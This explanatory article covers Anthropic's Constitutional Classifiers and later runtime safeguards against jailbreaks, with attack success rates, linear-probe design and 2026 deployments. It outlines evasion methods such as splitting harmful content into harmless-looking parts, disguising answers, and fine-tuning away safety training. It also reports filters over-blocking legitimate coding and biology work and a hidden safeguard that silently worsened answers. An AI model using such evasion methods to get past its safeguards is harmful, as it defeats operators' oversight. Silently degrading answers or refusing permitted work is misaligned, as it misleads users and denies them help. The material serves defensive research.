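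Sharma and colleagues imagined a process with several steps, each needing a detailed answer. If the chance of getting each answer is 60%, the chance of getting all ten in a ten-step process is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. This is only an illustration, since it treats the steps as independent and ignores repeated attempts, but it explains why they emphasized universal jailbreaks so heavily.

The prototype achieved these results by blocking about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, which would make it unusable as a product. Anthropic later reported that participants in a bug bounty had found one universal jailbreak against the first classifiers.

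### The same model with and without classifiers

Sharma and colleagues measured the contribution of each part by running a random tenth of the testers' prompts against several versions of the system:

| Version | Attack success |
|---|---|
| Claude without safety training | About 16% |
| Claude with safety training | About 14% |
| With safety training and the input classifier | 2% |
| With safety training and both classifiers | 0.5% |

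Even the model without safety training seldom gave a harmful answer, probably because the testers had changed the meaning of many questions to get them past the classifiers. On these prompts, the classifiers did far more to prevent harmful answers than the safety training did.

A second test used a more practical version, with smaller and cheaper classifiers based on Claude 3.5 Haiku and a longer list of permitted content. The test included 5,681 jailbreak attempts about chemical weapons, using techniques left out of the training data. These attempts succeeded 86% of the time against Claude 3.5 Sonnet with its ordinary safety training and less than 5% of the time with the classifiers added.

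The 86% is so high because the researchers had kept only prompts that worked on a model without safety training. In both tests, safety training stopped only about one in seven or eight of the attacks that would otherwise have worked. That is a poor result, but it doesn't show how well the training handles direct requests, because people had designed these prompts to get past safeguards. The second test also used a fixed set of prompts, unlike the human programme.

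The practical version increased refusals by 0.38 percentage points on a sample of 5,000 Claude.ai conversations, or about 19 more refusals. The increase was more noticeable for questions about chemistry. The classifiers added 23.7% to the computation needed for each answer. The improved method had a false-positive rate of about 1.74% on ordinary traffic when its rules covered all four kinds of weapon instead of chemical weapons alone.

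### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei et al., 2026) describes two weaknesses that further testing exposed. Some attacks broke up the harmful content so that no single part looked suspicious, and others disguised the answer so that it looked harmless to a classifier that had not seen the question. Such attacks also made the model less capable. Two of them lowered Claude Opus 4's score on a set of difficult science questions from 74.2% to 32.3% in one case and 49% in the other. The gap between the two suggests that attackers could find versions that reduce the model's capability less.

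The first change was an *exchange classifier*, which reads the answer together with the question. This increased the compute needed for the safeguard by about 50%. To reduce it, the researchers added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic first and passes about 10% on to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag there only triggers a second check.

The final version replaces the small classifier with a linear probe on the hidden states that the guarded model has already produced:

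z_t = w · h_t + b

Here h_t contains the hidden states from all layers at token t, and w and b are learned in training. A higher z_t means the exchange looks more harmful. For a model with 27 billion weights, the probe needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations, over 20,000 times as many.

Each training label covers a whole exchange, so if a harmful exchange and a harmless one begin with the same innocent words, ordinary training would push the probe towards a probability of 0.5 on those words. Cunningham and colleagues therefore average the scores over 16 tokens and weight each position's loss by exp(z̄_t), where z̄_t is the averaged score. If an exchange had only two positions, with averaged scores of −3 and 2, the first would get 0.7% of the weight and the second 99.3%. The probe can then score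 the innocent opening as harmless with little penalty, while a confident false alarm adds heavily to the loss.

If the probe's score is high enough, a larger classifier reads the exchange too, and the system combines the two:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

If the probe's score is 2 and the classifier's is −3, the combined score is −0.25, so a low score from the larger classifier can outweigh a suspicious score from the probe. In a test on about 7,000 stored exchanges, a probe and a classifier together stopped more attacks than either alone or two classifiers together, because their errors overlapped less.

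Human testers attacked each design, this time with eight questions. The table shows the number of high-risk vulnerabilities, which are attacks that got more than five of the questions answered in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give.

| Design | Added computation (first design = 100) | Attempts | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per 1,000 attempts | Ordinary requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
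| Separate input and output classifiers | 100 | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150 | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.038% |
| Two classifiers in sequence | 27.8 | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then classifier | 3.5 | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.050% |

The saving in computation is large and clear, but the gain in robustness is less certain because testers found so few high-risk vulnerabilities. At the first design's rate, they would have found about 3.7 on average in 198,000 attempts and, if discoveries are independent, one or none about 12% of the time. The designs also guarded different Claude models, although Cunningham and colleagues think this mattered little.

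Other results, however, also suggest that the later designs were harder to jailbreak. Four attacks on the first design got all eight questions answered, after an average of 27 hours' work. One attack did so against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody managed it against the final design in an estimated 1,736 hours. But experts outside the programme found universal jailbreaks for the third design, with considerable effort and automated tools, so a bounty programme can miss universal jailbreaks that exist.

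Cunningham and colleagues compare their final refusal rate of 0.05% with the 0.38% reported in the 2025 paper. A fairer comparison is with the 0.073% they measured for the earlier design in their own tests, which makes the improvement much smaller. They measured the 0.05% on a month of real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5, without blocking any of it.

### Filters compared with weight changes

| | Change to the weights | Runtime filter |
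|---|---|---|
| What it alters | How the model computes its answers | Which prompts and answers get through |
| Who can remove it | Anyone able to fine-tune the model | Whoever runs the system |
| Downloadable weights | The protection comes with the model | Users can run the model without the filter |
| Cost per answer | Usually none | 23.7% more computation in the 2025 system, far less in its successor |
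| Speed of update | Requires a new version of the model | Days or weeks, with the model unchanged |
| Over-refusal | Results from training and is hard to adjust afterwards | Depends on the rules and on an adjustable threshold |
| Visibility of attempts | A refusal looks like any other answer | The operator can record every flag |
| What it can catch | Many kinds of harm, including ones nobody wrote a rule for | Harmful answers that the model gives despite its training, in the fields the filter covers |

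For downloadable models, the filter's main weakness is that it is a separate program, so a user can run the model without it. Safety training has to be undone, although 100 harmful examples were enough to do that to Llama-2-7B-Chat. A linear probe has the same weakness as other filters, and the developer also has to train a new one for each model because it uses that model's hidden states.

On a hosted service, keeping the classifiers separate from the model is an advantage because the operator can apply a strict threshold to the public and a looser one to approved researchers with a single set of weights. Doing this through training alone would require either two models or one that reliably distinguishes between the two groups.

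Repeated attempts can defeat a model that refuses almost every time, and a record of flags helps the operator notice an attacker who keeps trying. But most flags will be false alarms if harmful requests are rare. Suppose that 10 requests in a million are harmful, and that the filter catches nine of them and flags 0.05% of all traffic. It then raises 500 flags, of which 491 are mistakes. Because a single flag is probably a mistake, it is much weaker evidence against a user than twenty flags in an hour.

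A filter covers less than safety training does. One built to catch weapons requests won't stop harassment or fraud, and a filter that only blocks can't write the cautious but useful answer that safe-completion training rewards. Neither method easily recognises a harmful plan that someone has split into ordinary questions across many conversations. Finding such a plan requires analysing stored traffic.

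### Two requests

Suppose one user asks how to purify a restricted chemical that can be used as a weapon. Another, a medical student, asks how the same chemical harms the body and how hospitals treat people exposed to it.

A model with safety training and no filter will very likely refuse the first request. If the user disguises the request well enough that the model begins to comply, it will probably continue, because ordinary safety training mostly affects the first few tokens of a response. A well-trained model answers the student, but a model edited to refuse when it processes particular words might not, because both requests name the same chemical.

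The input classifier should block the first request before the model answers. If the disguise works on that classifier too, the output classifier can still stop the answer when the purification steps begin to appear. If the answer is also disguised, an exchange classifier is more likely to recognise it than one that sees only the answer. The student's question should get through if the rules list medical questions as permitted, but a cautious operator may block the whole subject.

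When a system has both safeguards, a harmful answer reaches the user only if both fail:

P(harmful answer) = P(model complies) × P(filter misses it | model complies)

On the testers' prompts, the safety-trained model complied 14% of the time and the full system failed 0.5% of the time, so the filter missed about 3.6% of the answers it needed to catch. Estimating this miss rate from typical harmful answers would be a mistake, because attackers look for prompts that defeat both safeguards. If the model still complied 14% of the time but the filter missed half of those answers, the full system would fail 7% of the time. The study of twelve defences shows how far adaptive attackers can raise such rates.

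The model's and the filter's mistakes on harmless requests also add up. If the model refuses 2% of harmless requests and the filter blocks 1% of the rest, almost 3% of harmless requests fail.

### Deployed systems in 2026

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 for general use in June 2026 with classifiers for three areas: cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and *distillation*, which means copying a model's abilities by training another model on its answers. When a classifier flags a request, the less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it instead, and the user is told. At launch, Anthropic said this happened in fewer than 5% of sessions. Axios reported in *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) that Claude Mythos 5, the same model with some safeguards lifted, went to a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers.

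A false alarm does less harm when the request goes to a weaker model instead of being refused. The medical student still gets an answer, and probably a good one. This allowed Anthropic to begin with very broad filters that caught most questions about biology and chemistry.

In more than 1,000 hours of testing, participants in an external bug bounty found no universal jailbreak for Fable 5. In a static test, an outside partner sent it harmful cybersecurity requests, both plain and combined with 30 public jailbreak techniques, and it complied with none. The UK AI Security Institute made progress towards a universal jailbreak in only a brief testing period. All three results are for the whole system, so they don't show how much of the protection came from the model's own training.

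Three days after the launch, the US government placed export controls on both models after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way past Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic suspended access for everyone. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the method got the model to identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to show how to exploit one, which several weaker models could also do. By 30 June, 18 days after the controls took effect, the company had trained a new classifier that blocked the method in over 99% of cases. The classifier also raised more false alarms during routine coding and debugging.

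Anthropic explains the classifiers' high rate of false alarms as a deliberate *safety margin*. They block many requests that are probably harmless, so that a jailbreak that gets slightly past the boundary still reaches only harmless material. A wide margin makes minor jailbreaks less dangerous, but it also blocks legitimate users' requests every day.

Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) describes how the company rewrote its biology classifier's rules in August to set out harmless uses in more detail, then retrained the classifier. This reduced the number of biology requests sent to the weaker model by about 85%. Questions about symptoms or laboratory results now usually get through, but questions about virology, toxicology and molecular design still do not. Some of these professional questions are hard to distinguish from harmful ones by their content. For example,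 scientists had to isolate toxic components of snake venom to develop captopril, a drug for high blood pressure.

Fable 5.1 followed in September. Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1* reports that the cybersecurity safeguards intervened about 60% less often per session in the company's coding tool. Part of this reduction came from Anthropic's decision to let the model look for vulnerabilities in source code, rather than from better classification. The company continued to block exploit development.

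The two versions of this model have identical weights, so comparing them gives an unusually clean measure of how much a filter reduces performance. On Terminal-Bench 4.0, a test of coding tasks, Mythos 5.1 scored 60.9% and Fable 5.1 scored 55.8%. The software blogger paddo (2026), in *The Cage Is in the Table Now*, attributes the gap to cybersecurity safeguards that intervened in tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. paddo also points out that every successful attack in Anthropic's own tests ran on the fallback model. For those requests, safety depended on the weaker model's limited abilities as well as its willingness to refuse.

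Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the 5.1 models identifies which version each test used. Mythos 5.1, tested without the additional safeguards, rarely refused harmless requests on sensitive topics, but it responded badly to single harmful requests somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Safety instructions in the prompt that Claude.ai adds to each conversation improved the results. For the guarded Fable 5.1, Anthropic found no evidence of a critical-severity jailbreak. Comparing the two models' results does not measure the filter's effect, because the first test covers many kinds of harmful request and the second covers attacks on the cybersecurity safeguards.

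The November release kept the same arrangement. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes one underlying model with two levels of safeguards. Organisations that work in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for the less restricted version. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, also says the safeguards are the only difference between them. OpenAI has also used two-stage filters. According to Cunningham and colleagues, a fast classifier first checks whether a conversation concerns a high-risk subject such as biology, and a second classifier that needs more compute examines only the conversations that do.

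Some safeguards combine a filter with a change inside the model. In ToxEdit, a classifier determines when an edited matrix takes effect. Fable 5 launched with a hidden safeguard against requests for help with developing competing AI models. Willison (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that this safeguard could alter the prompt, add *steering vectors* to the model's hidden states, or apply a small fine-tuned change to the weights, and would affect about 0.03% of traffic. Because it was hidden, users could not tell when an answer was worse than the model could have given. Anthropic later replaced it with a fallback to an Opus model.

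Visible fallbacks also make outside testing harder. *Claude Fable 5’s Benchmark Problems* reports that several independent organisations could not evaluate Fable 5 fully because it refused some of their prompts or passed them to Opus 4.8. Some also withheld their private test questions because Anthropic had begun storing all traffic to the model for 30 days, which it uses to look for new jailbreaks and attacks spread over many requests.
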